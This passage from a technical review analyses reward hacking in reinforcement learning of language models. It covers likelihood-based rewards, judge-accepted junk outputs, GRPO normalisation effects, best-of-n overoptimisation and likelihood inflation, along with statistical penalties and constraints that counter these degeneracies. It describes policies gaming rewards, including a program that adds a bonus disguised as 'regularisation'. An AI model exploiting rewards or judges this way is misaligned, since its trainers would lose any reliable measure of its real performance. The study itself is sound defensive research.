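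They compared the log-probability reward with a reward equal to the plain probability, which can't fall below 0. Suppose one style of reasoning always gives the reference answer a probability of 0.5, while a bolder style gives it 0.9 in 60% of attempts and 0.001 in the rest. The bolder style has the higher average probability, 0.54 against 0.50. But the attempts that nearly rule out the reference answer pull its average log-probability down to −2.83, against −0.69 for the first style, so a log reward trains the model to hedge.

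The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct show this hedging. MATH contains problems with short answers, and NuminaProof contains long mathematical proofs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of the reference answer, so lower is better.

| Reward | MATH, most likely answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, reasoning tokens |
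|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 | – | – |
| Plain probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability per token | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards work about equally well if the model gives its most likely answer. The log-trained model has by far the best perplexity because, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain, it is not confident when it is wrong. It does worse when it samples its answers at random, because it has spread some probability over the alternatives.

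JEPO, a variant from Tang and colleagues (2025), helps to isolate the effect of having no lower limit. It averages the probabilities over a group of four reasoning attempts before taking the logarithm, so if three attempts are equally good, a disastrous fourth can lower the reward by at most 0.29 nats. In the four comparisons that Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran with groups of four, sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher with JEPO than with the ordinary log reward, and perplexity was worse. We would expect this if the heavy penalty for single failures causes the hedging, although each comparison rests on only two runs.

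On long answers, it helps that the log reward has no lower limit. Before training, the model gives the proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 nats per token. At that average, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Reasoning that makes the proof a thousand times more likely adds almost nothing to a plain-probability reward, but adds 6.9 nats to a log reward. As a result, training with plain probability left the perplexity of the proofs unchanged, as the table shows.

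A bounded reward can also give a usable signal. The average probability per token, which always lies between 0 and 1, did nearly as well as the log-probability on the proofs, though Kwiatkowski and colleagues found it noisier in training.

### Why the reasoning got shorter

On the proofs, the log reward cut the reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, which is effectively no reasoning. The model's perplexity matched that of one trained to predict the answer directly. On the short-answer problems, the reasoning shrank early in training and then recovered.

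The average-probability reward has a floor, yet it shortened the reasoning on the proofs just as much as the log rewards did, so the missing floor doesn't seem to explain the shortening there. A missing floor could still favor shorter reasoning, since a long chain has more chances to commit to something that rules out the reference answer. It may contribute to the early dip on short answers, which occurred with the log rewards but not with the probability rewards.

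Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the start of the decline. They used the untrained model to generate 1,000 chains of reasoning for each of 100 questions, and found that for a given question, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning. The proofs were also more probable directly after the question than after a chain of reasoning. Shortening the reasoning is then a legitimate way to raise the reward, since it makes the model better at predicting the reference answer, and it is a failure only if the designer wanted the model to learn to reason.

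Two attempts to stop the reasoning from getting shorter, a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning, kept it longer, but the reference answers became less probable. Training the model beforehand to answer after a chain of reasoning kept the reasoning at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results only matched those of supervised training.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain why reasoning never became useful on the long answers. They suggest that the model can do the necessary computation internally while it writes a long answer, or that learning which parts of a long chain help takes more training. Tang and colleagues did beat supervised training on long answers with JEPO, after training for about ten times as long.

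## Does a known degeneracy predict an exploit?

A policy can only learn an exploit that its reward allows, but the experiments so far show that it doesn't learn every one. In the Stan run, the policy wrote programs with enormous illegitimate rewards and then settled on honest ones. One model trained with the log score gave up on hard questions, while another kept answering similar ones. To find where the prediction breaks down, it helps to write out the argument behind it:

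1. The score can rise without the fit improving.
2. The policy can write an output that does this.
3. Sampling produces such an output during training.
4. Training makes that output more frequent.
5. Nothing in the evaluation cancels the gain.

If all five conditions hold, the policy should learn the exploit. We can determine by analysis whether the exploit would increase the reward and whether the policy can express it. How often sampling finds the exploit and how strongly training reinforces it are matters of degree, and most of the failed predictions are wrong about these.

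### The flaw and the means to use it

A proof that a degeneracy can raise the score gives little information about the size of the increase. Narrowing a Gaussian spike keeps adding to the score, so it can produce a large reward. Steepening the slope of a classifier that separates the data is also a degeneracy, but it adds almost nothing once the slope is steep.

Whether the policy can express the exploit depends on what it may write. No program can put an infinite density on a coin flip, but general-purpose modelling languages give users a lot of freedom. Karwowski and colleagues list eight sets of tools, including Stan, PyMC, Pyro and Turing.jl, each with a documented way to add an arbitrary term to the log-probability. BUGS and JAGS, two older languages, have no direct command for this, but users get the same effect by inventing an extra observation.

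### How often sampling finds the exploit

Algorithms that fit a Gaussian mixture often stop at the good local maximum, but a policy samples whole outputs, so whether the degeneracy leads to an exploit depends on how often the policy samples a bad output.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured this by training a small language model, the policy, on mathematics, using another model's verdicts as the reward. Such judges sometimes accept junk as a correct answer, for example a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The paper defines the exposure of each kind of junk as the number of responses per training step, multiplied by the rate at which the policy writes it and the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6 rewarded exploits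 per step.

Only 19 of the untouched policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns studied, which is at most one rewarded exploit every 36 steps. In control runs of 300 steps, the policy learned none of the patterns, although the judge would have accepted several.

Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy on examples that included the junk, so that it wrote each pattern more often. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs that started this way. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the judge's highest acceptance rate in only 6. Knowing the flaw in the score therefore identified the first exploit half as often as knowing both the flaw and the policy's habits. The evidence comes from one small model with planted habits, although planting them made it possible to test their effect experimentally.

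A pattern became dominant only after between 234 and 804 responses containing it had been rewarded. Each of the two PyMC runs produced far fewer programs with rewards above 0, so the runs may have been too short for an exploit to become dominant. The comparison is loose because a judge's verdict is yes or no, while a single PyMC exploit could score 20 nats more than an honest program.

An equation from evolutionary biology shows why an exploit can look absent for a long time and then spread quickly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for trained models. The change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. If a share *p* of outputs contain an exploit, and training multiplies their probability by *w* on average, the share changes by

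*p*(*w* − 1)

Doubling an exploit's share of outputs adds 0.01 percentage points if it appears in one output per 10,000, and ten points if it appears in a tenth of them. If no output shows the exploit, its share stays at zero. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update. But *w* is known only after the update, which makes the equation more useful for explaining growth than for forecasting it.

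### What normalisation does to one huge reward

In standard GRPO, how much training raises or lowers an output's probability depends on its advantage, the number of standard deviations between its reward and the group's mean. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of *G* outputs can exceed √(*G* − 1), which is about 2.65 for a group of eight.

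Suppose seven honest programs earn rewards evenly spaced from −2.6 to −2.0, and the eighth program varies:

| Reward of the eighth program | Its advantage | Best honest program | Worst honest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 (also honest) | 0 | 1.60 | −1.60 |
| 20 | 2.64 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| 1,842 | 2.65 | −0.377 | −0.378 |

Raising the exploit's reward from 20 to 1,842 barely changes how strongly training favors it, but the gap between the best and worst honest programs shrinks from 3.2 to 0.08 and then to 0.001. Training then makes all the honest programs less likely by almost the same amount, so the policy learns almost nothing about which one fits best. An exploit can therefore slow learning about the honest programs even if the policy never adopts it.

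Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if seven rewards are equal and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth gets the same advantage as one right answer among seven wrong ones. So how much an exploit raises the reward may matter much less than how often it occurs. Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens this effect when the difference is minute.

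In the PyMC runs, by contrast, Karwowski and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so their clamp at +20 nats did limit an exploit's advantage. With the other programs near −2, a clamped exploit had an advantage of about 22, while an unclamped one could have had an advantage in the hundreds. Even the clamped advantage was much larger than the nat or two by which honest programs typically differ.

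With yes-or-no rewards, normalisation gives exploits a larger advantage on hard prompts because rewards are rarer there. Lyu and colleagues' vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

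Clipping in these algorithms usually limits the update, not the reward. Li and colleagues show that once training has raised a well-rewarded output's probability ratio above an upper bound, that output no longer contributes to the gradient. This protection has two gaps. First, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the ratio is still 1 on the first update after sampling, so clipping has no effect on the expected advantage. Second, the ratio is usually computed per token or averaged over tokens. With a bound of 1.28 per token, the probability of a 20-token exploit could in principle rise 139-fold before clipping stopped it.

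### What the evaluation can cancel

Fresh test data remove the gain from a spike, but not the gain from the squared residuals in the Stan run. Blocking one exploit may also leave others open. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had previously won. A different pattern then took hold, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

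The Stan run is the hardest case for the five-premise argument, since all five premises seem to hold but the policy did not adopt the exploit. Training presumably made the exploit more likely each time it appeared, but it appeared rarely, and the policy's outputs were becoming less varied. The conclusion should therefore be only that the policy will learn the exploit if it finds it often enough before it stops exploring.

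### Bounded scores can fail too

Limiting the reward can reduce hacking, but it doesn't guarantee safety. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower reward ceiling substantially reduced hacking in models trained with PPO, an older method that doesn't compare outputs within a group. A ceiling helps when the bad outputs are the ones with extreme rewards, but not when they can score highly without exceeding it.

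Best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, makes the problem easy to see. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score equals the true quality up to 0.95, but every output above 0.95 is worthless. The average quality of the chosen output is then

*n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

It rises from 0.45 at *n* = 1 to 0.62 at *n* = 4, then falls to 0.52 at *n* = 10 and 0.07 at *n* = 50. The score always stays between 0 and 1.

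Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove a general version. As best-of-*n* selection gets stronger, true quality changes direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They first rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. This doesn't change which response is chosen, even if the original scores are unbounded, because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores.

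### A likelihood bonus of at most 0.1

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a bounded likelihood reward on instructions that a program can check. If a user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence, for example, a program can check the emojis but not the explanation. The paper found that training on such checks alone makes models meet the constraints and neglect the request. One model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered only "config".

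Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and a response *y*,

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) + a constant

The checker stands in for the first term on the right. The reward ignores the second, which is the likelihood of the response given the request alone. The natural repair is to add it back as a bonus. Here the bonus was 0.1 times the exponential of the response's average log-probability per token, measured under a frozen copy of the original model. It was therefore at most 0.1, while the checker's reward could reach 1. A response received the bonus only if it met at least one constraint.

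They tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, along with their own alternative, CALIF. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the quality of the responses.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
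| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without its lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without its upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

With the likelihood bonus, the log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 while quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses became more than three times as long and very repetitive. The share of adjacent token pairs in a response that were distinct fell from 71% before training to 18% afterwards. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation.

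Training on the checker alone had already lowered quality to 2.16, so the bonus does not account for all of the drop. But the bonus clearly changed the kind of failure, from short, improbable responses with the checker alone to long, predictable ones.

It did so with a very small reward. A response at −1.50 nats per token receives a bonus of 0.022, and one at −0.68 receives 0.051. Group normalisation may explain how a difference of 0.03 could have such an effect. When all eight responses to a prompt meet the same number of constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage. Yoon and colleagues did not test this explanation. Training the same model without the division would test it.

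### Why the most likely text is not typical text

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Its probability is still only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so nobody will ever see it. Sequences with exactly 60 heads are far more likely as a group because there are about 10²⁸ of them. Typical sequences have an average log-probability near −0.67 nats per toss, compared with −0.51 for the most likely sequence.

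Similarly, good writing contains some surprising words, so its log-likelihood is well below the maximum. Text with a log-likelihood far above the usual level is also unusual. Repeating a phrase is an easy way to produce such text, because a language model assigns a phrase a higher probability after it has appeared several times.

This does not contradict the earlier result that the log score rewards honest models. There, the data came from the world and the modeller chose the model. Here the model is fixed and the policy chooses the data. If π is the policy and *p* is the frozen model, the expected reward from a log-likelihood is

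average of log *p*(*y*) = −H(π) − KL(π‖*p*)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Matching *p* reduces the KL term to zero, but the policy can score higher still by becoming less varied. The best policy always writes the single most likely response. Surprise-minimising agents, which also choose their own data, can raise their reward by standing still for much the same reason.

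Averaging over tokens affects the form of the exploit. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-likelihood, so rewarding the total favours short responses. Rewarding the average instead favours padding with predictable tokens. As a rough illustration, if the original 485 tokens stay at −1.50 nats each and the model adds 1,192 tokens at −0.35 (a probability of about 70% each), the average rises to −0.68, the level that Yoon and colleagues observed, while the total falls from −728 to about −1,145.

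### Aiming for a range

CALIF rewards a likelihood within a range rather than the highest likelihood. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without it. Yoon and colleagues compute the log-likelihood per token of both, given the request alone, and use them as the lower and upper limits for that prompt. A response between the limits that meets at least one constraint receives the checker's reward plus 0.1. A response below the lower limit receives only the checker's reward, and one above the upper limit receives no reward.

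The upper limit comes from a response the model sampled, so it reflects typical text rather than the most likely text. Without it, the log-likelihood rose and quality fell to 3.51, even though every response above the lower limit then received the same bonus. Padding a response may have been an easier way to pass that limit than improving the answer. Removing only the lower limit made responses even shorter than they were with the checker alone.

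Across five model configurations, CALIF raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6%, while quality stayed about the same (4.51 before training and 4.59 after). Training on the checker alone raised the share to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. On three other benchmarks, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker alone beat them in 14. CALIF meets fewer constraints than training on the checker alone in order to keep the answers useful, and it relies on the original model already answering plain requests well. The plain likelihood bonus and CALIF's bonus are both at most 0.1, so they differ in where the reward is highest.

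### Predicting the direction and the timing

Knowing a reward's degeneracy lets one predict fairly reliably which direction training will take. Someone who rewards the average log-likelihood can expect repetition and watch for it from the first step. Someone who adds a log score for confidence can watch for wrong answers given with zero confidence. But the prediction has to account for the whole reward. When Yoon and colleagues removed CALIF's lower limit, every passing response below the ceiling received the same bonus, so the checker determined the direction and the log-likelihood fell to −6.83.

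Whether and when a policy learns an exploit also depends on training details that are not in the formula for the score. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in coding environments with two known loopholes, and recorded when at least half of a model's outputs exploited them. A model that started with more exploits sometimes took longer to reach that point. For the same starting model, the timing varied with the order of the prompts, the number of samples per prompt and the learning rate. It also varied by chance between runs of the same recipe.

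Lyu and colleagues predicted when exploitation would start, but they kept the training settings fixed and fitted their forecast to earlier runs. Deng and colleagues also used earlier runs, fitting a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the median timing for eight new recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each new recipe. That is accurate enough to help choose a recipe, but the prediction relied on observing models learn the same loopholes and could not have come from analyzing the reward alone.

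## Penalising the likelihood

In penalised likelihood, statisticians who know where a likelihood goes to infinity subtract a term that goes to infinity faster there. The difference has a finite maximum, and with a well-chosen term that maximum is close to the best ordinary fit. In reward design, the method works only against exploits whose growth the designer can predict.

### A penalty on the spike

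Narrowing a Gaussian spike to a width *s* raises the log-likelihood by about −ln *s*. If we charge *a*/*s*² for the width, where *a* is a small positive number, the net gain is

−ln *s* − *a*/*s*²

The net gain is highest at *s* = √(2*a*). With *a* = 0.01, the best width is 0.14, which gives a net gain of about 1.5 nats. A spike of width 0.01 gains 4.6 nats but incurs a penalty of 100.

The same penalty leaves the log-likelihood of the earlier five-observation mixture at −7.5 near *s* = 1.05, but lowers it to −9.8 at *s* = 0.1 and −107 at *s* = 0.01. This makes the sensible local peak the highest point on the curve.

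A penalty of 2 ln(1/*s*) would also stop a spike on a single observation. But a spike on a value that occurs three times adds 3 ln(1/*s*) to the log-likelihood, so the penalised log-likelihood would still grow without limit as *s* approaches 0. The penalty *a*/*s*² prevents this because it grows faster than any multiple of ln(1/*s*).

### How strong the penalty must be

Ridolfi and Idier (2002), in *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions*, give two conditions that keep the penalised likelihood bounded. They multiply the likelihood by a factor *p*(σ) that depends on the curves' spreads. The factor must be bounded, and for every sample size *N*, *p*(σ)/σₖᴺ must go to zero as any spread σₖ goes to zero. The second condition is enough to offset the likelihood's growth as a spread shrinks, because a mixture's density is at most a constant divided by its smallest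 spread, so the likelihood of *N* observations grows no faster than that spread to the power −*N*.

A bounded objective can still have its maximum in the wrong place. Ciuperca, Ridolfi and Idier (2003), in *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Normal Mixtures*, therefore set out to prove that the penalised estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues found "a few loose steps" in the proof and replaced it with their own. They add a function *p̃*ₙ(σ) to the log-likelihood, negative where it acts as a charge, and require three things:

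1. The total penalty is a sum of one term per curve.
2. At any fixed σ above zero, *p̃*ₙ(σ) becomes negligible relative to *n* as *n* grows. Wherever it is positive, its largest value must also become negligible relative to *n*.
3. Once *n* is large enough, *p̃*ₙ(σ) ≤ 4(ln *n*)² ln σ for every σ up to 8/(*nM*), where *M* is 8 or the highest density of the true distribution, whichever is larger.

The third condition makes the penalty large enough to offset what a very narrow curve can add to the log-likelihood. Such a curve gains only on observations close to its centre, and each of those adds at most about ln(1/σ). Chen and colleagues prove that for spreads this small, in large samples, no centre has more than 4(ln *n*)² observations that close. The penalty must therefore be at least the product of these two bounds, about 4(ln *n*)² ln(1/σ).

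Tanaka (2007), in *Strong consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator for finite mixtures*, shows that a much weaker penalty also works. With *K* curves, the penalty on each need only be at least *K* ln(1/σ) − *n*ᵈ, up to a constant, for some *d* below 1. With two curves, 100 observations and *d* = ½, that requires no penalty until σ falls below about 0.007. This is enough because a spike of extremely small width covers at most one observation.

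### How weak it must be

The second condition keeps the penalty from distorting the fit. Chen and colleagues recommend

−(1/*n*) × Σ (*S*/σⱼ² + ln σⱼ²)

where *S* is the variance of the observations between the lower and upper quartiles. With *S* = 1 and *n* = 100, the main term is the *a*/*s*² penalty with *a* = 0.01, so a spike can gain about 1.5 nats. With 10,000 observations it can gain about 3.8. Meanwhile, a model that fits worse than the truth by 0.01 nats per observation loses 1 nat on the smaller sample and 100 on the larger. The spike's best gain grows like ½ ln *n*, so the cost of a bad fit eventually exceeds it.

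The proof for two curves uses the same reasoning. If both are very narrow, at least half of the observations lie far from both centres, where the density is tiny. If only one is narrow, the penalty cancels the gain from its narrowness, and what remains fits worse than the truth by an amount proportional to *n*. If neither is narrow, an older theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz applies.

In the published version, condition 2 also limits the penalty's positive values, which prevents the penalty from pulling the estimate to an arbitrary value. An earlier draft of the same work, Chen, Tan and Zhang's *Consistency of Penalized MLE for Normal Mixtures in Mean and Variance*, restricted the penalty only at the true parameters and at very small spreads. A "penalty" that added *n*² to the score whenever a spread equalled 5 could have met those conditions, and it would have pulled the estimate to 5.

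### The penalty in practice

Adding the penalty barely changes the EM algorithm. Ridolfi and Idier use a factor proportional to σ^(−2β) exp(−α/σ²) for each curve, which is also an inverse-gamma prior on its variance. The new variance at each round is then

(2α + weighted sum of squared deviations) / (2β + total weight)

With α = β = 0.4, a curve that sits on one observation gets a variance of about 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 in the next round, so the algorithm moves it away from the spike.

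Ridolfi and Idier tested this on 400 simulated datasets, each drawn from a mixture with one very narrow curve. Ordinary EM produced a variance of zero 29 times with 25 observations per dataset and three times with 75. The penalised version never did, but it overestimated the narrow curve's true variance of 0.01. Its smallest estimate was 0.046 with 25 observations and 0.026 with 75.

They also fitted three clusters to the population and density of 312 French towns, starting from 800 random positions. Of the 2,400 spread estimates from ordinary EM, 637 were zero and another 150 were below 0.01. The best ordinary fit that had not collapsed looked much like the best penalised fit, so the penalty mainly prevented wasted runs.

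Collapse is more common when the model has more curves than the data need. Chen and colleagues drew data from a single bell curve, fitted mixtures by ordinary EM, and counted how many of 5,000 runs ended with a variance below 10⁻³² or above 10³²:

| Curves fitted | 100 observations | 500 observations | 2,500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 209 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 355 | 33 | 1 |
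| 5 | 735 | 138 | 23 |

The penalised fits were about as accurate as the best ordinary fits that had not collapsed, with average errors within 5% of each other in every setting.

A penalty on narrow spreads does not remove unnecessary curves. Fitting two curves to 2,500 observations from one bell curve gave a larger error than fitting one curve to 100 such observations. *Statistical inference for normal mixtures with unknown number of components* (Huang, Tang and Yao, 2022) uses a different penalised likelihood that also selects the number of curves.

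The penalty must also adjust to the unit of measurement. Chen and colleagues tried a version with fixed constants, 0.4 × (1/σ² + ln σ²) per curve, which is lowest at a variance of 1, whatever the unit. For a mixture with variances of 1 and 3, the penalty on the true model is about 1 nat. Dividing the data by 10 raises it to about 50 nats. With 100 observations rescaled this way, the estimate of the larger variance averaged about 31 times its true value. The recommended penalty avoids this because *S* changes with the unit too.

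### Firth's correction for separated data

A mild penalty is enough for separated data. Because the log-likelihood can't exceed zero, any penalty that grows without bound as the parameter grows gives a finite optimum.

In 1993, David Firth proposed adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix to the log-likelihood. He wanted to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates, but the correction also deals with separation. For *x* successes in *n* trials, the information about the log-odds is *np*(1 − *p*), so the penalised likelihood is proportional to

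*p*^(*x* + ½) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x* + ½)

This is the likelihood with half a success and half a failure added, and its maximum is at (*x* + ½)/(*n* + 1). Ten trials without a success now give an estimate of 0.045 instead of 0. Ten wins out of ten give log-odds of ln 21, or about 3.04, instead of infinity. For the four separated points in the earlier logistic regression, the slope is about 1.4.

The correction would suit preference data. If each pair had its own free parameter, one judgement would give the winner a probability of 0.75 and a score 1.1 higher than the loser's. But most neural reward models have more parameters than comparisons. The determinant is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity everywhere, so the correction can't be used as it stands.

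A simpler option is to subtract *c* times the squared gap between the two scores from the log-likelihood. For a single judgement, the best gap is then 2.8 with *c* = 0.01 and 4.7 with *c* = 0.001. The gap is finite, but its size depends largely on the designer's choice of *c*.

### Penalties as reward design

To penalise an exploit, the designer has to know which quantity becomes extreme and how fast the reward grows as it does. For a spike, the reward grows logarithmically as the width shrinks. A bonus written into a program has no such rate. The PyMC program that added a constant could just as easily have added a million nats, and the Stan program that rewarded squared residuals had no width to penalise.

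The trusted evaluator must compute the penalty, because a policy that writes its own penalty can add a bonus instead and label it "regularisation", as one program did. The evaluator also has to find every place where a program can concentrate density. A penalty on the standard deviations of bell curves would miss a uniform distribution over an interval of width one millionth, whose density is a million.

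The recommended penalty takes its scale, *S*, from the data, which is safe only if the policy can't influence the data. A surprise-minimising agent could repeat one state until *S* fell to zero. The main term would then vanish, and the remaining logarithmic term would reward narrow curves.

The consistency theorems also assume large samples, whereas Karwowski and colleagues scored programs on three coin flips or eight regression points. The earlier exploit for the five observations put a narrow curve on each point. With a penalty of *a*/*s*² on each curve and *a* = 0.01, the best width is 0.14 and the exploit scores −5.4, still above the single bell curve's −7.5. With *a* = 0.05, the single curve scores higher. For small samples, the designer therefore has to check that the penalty ranks honest models first, because a finite maximum doesn't guarantee that ranking.

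### Penalties compared with reward caps

A cap limits the reward from an exploit, but the exploit still increases the reward. The table compares, for the same five observations, the cap of +20 nats that Karwowski and colleagues used with a penalty of 0.05/*s*² per curve.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Capped at 20 | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Five spikes, width 0.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −26 |
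| Five spikes, width 0.01 | 10.4 | 10.4 | −2,490 |
| Five spikes, width 0.001 | 21.9 | 20 | −249,978 |

Under the cap, every spiked model still scores higher than the honest one. The penalty reverses this order, but it can produce huge negative rewards. In GRPO's normalisation, a reward of −249,978 would make the differences between honest programs negligible, just as a huge positive reward does. A lower limit of, say, −30 would prevent this and still give the honest model the highest score.

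Caps are more useful when combined with a fixed penalty for detected exploits. In a separate run, Karwowski and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, judge each program, and imposed a penalty of 100 nats when GPT-5.2 was at least 80% confident of likelihood hacking. GPT-5.2 flagged five of 9,203 programs, three of them with enough confidence to incur the penalty.

Such a penalty depends on the judge rather than on a rate of divergence. Suppose an exploit earns the capped reward of 20 nats, an honest program averages −1.94, and the trainer subtracts 100 whenever the judge catches the exploit. The exploit then has the higher expected reward unless the judge catches it at least 22% of the time. Without the cap, a program could add 1,000 nats and score higher than the honest program even if the judge caught it every time.

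### Shaped rewards in preference training

Reward models trained on preferences rarely come with a known rate of divergence, so researchers have tried bending the reward curve instead. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

σ(*r* − *r*_ref)

where *r* is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and *r*_ref is its score for an answer from the starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's answer would be preferred.

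If the two scores are equal, the shaped reward is 0.5. A lead of 5 gives 0.993, and doubling the lead to 10 adds only 0.007. At the paper's KL penalty strength of 0.005, raising the lead from 5 to 10 offsets the penalty on a log-probability shift of 1,000 nats with the raw score, but only 1.3 nats with PAR.

The researchers trained the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

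| Reward | Win rate | Response length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Logarithm of a shifted sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Although clipping limits the reward, it did no better than the raw score. This is probably because the limits move with the mean, so the upper limit rises as the policy produces higher-scoring answers. Rescaling by the running range also adapts to the scores, but each new extreme widens the range, so the same improvement adds less to the reward.

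PAR doesn't change which answers score highest, because the sigmoid preserves their order. If the reward model scores an exploit above a good answer, so does PAR. The paper attributes much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, a second network in PPO that predicts future reward and learns poorly when rewards are very large. Consistent with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

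PAR has weaker theoretical support than penalised likelihood. Its theorem bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With the paper's γ of 0.999, that bound is a million, whereas any single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. The theorem also does not show that the highest-scoring policy is a good one.

In further tests, PPO with the raw score collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither method collapsed. PAR did little to improve a run's best checkpoint, but it kept the win rate high for longer, so developers had more time to stop training before the policy got worse.

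## Restricting the models that may be written

A penalty lowers the score of degenerate models, while a constraint excludes them from the search. Statisticians constrained mixtures by limiting the spreads their components may have. Karwowski and colleagues constrained probabilistic programs by limiting the language the policy writes in. These restrictions block different exploits, and some exploits still work under both.

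### A floor on the spreads

The simplest constraint is a minimum spread for every curve. Tanaka calls this the straightforward approach and justifies it with the consistency result mentioned earlier, from Redner's (1981) *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions*.

In the earlier five-observation example, an equal mixture of a broad curve and a curve of width *s* centred on 0.5 has a sensible peak of −7.5 near *s* = 1.05. The spike scores higher than that peak once *s* falls below about 0.025. Any floor on *s* between those two widths makes the sensible peak the best allowed fit. A floor of 0.01 is too low because the best allowed fit is then a spike of that width, which scores −6.6.

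The effect of a floor also depends on the unit of measurement. For the steel rods with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, a floor of 0.01 is harmless if we record lengths in millimetres. If we record them in metres, the floor is 10 millimetres, ten times the true standard deviation.

Setting a minimum standard deviation in reinforcement learning code is the same device. For the surprise-minimising agents described earlier, it limits the reward for standing still. But in a quiet environment the reward has no sensible peak elsewhere, so standing still remains the best policy.

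### A bound on the ratio of spreads

Hathaway's constraint compares the spreads with one another. If σᵢ is the spread of curve *i*, every pair of curves must satisfy

σᵢ/σⱼ ≥ *c*

where *c* is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. With *c* = 0.1, no curve may be more than ten times as wide as another. A change of unit multiplies every spread by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the constraint.

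The constraint works because a spike needs a broad curve to cover the other observations. If the narrowest curve has width *s*, the widest can be at most *s*/*c*, so narrowing one curve far enough forces all of them to narrow. Take the same two curves with *c* = 0.1, and make the broad one as wide as the rule allows:

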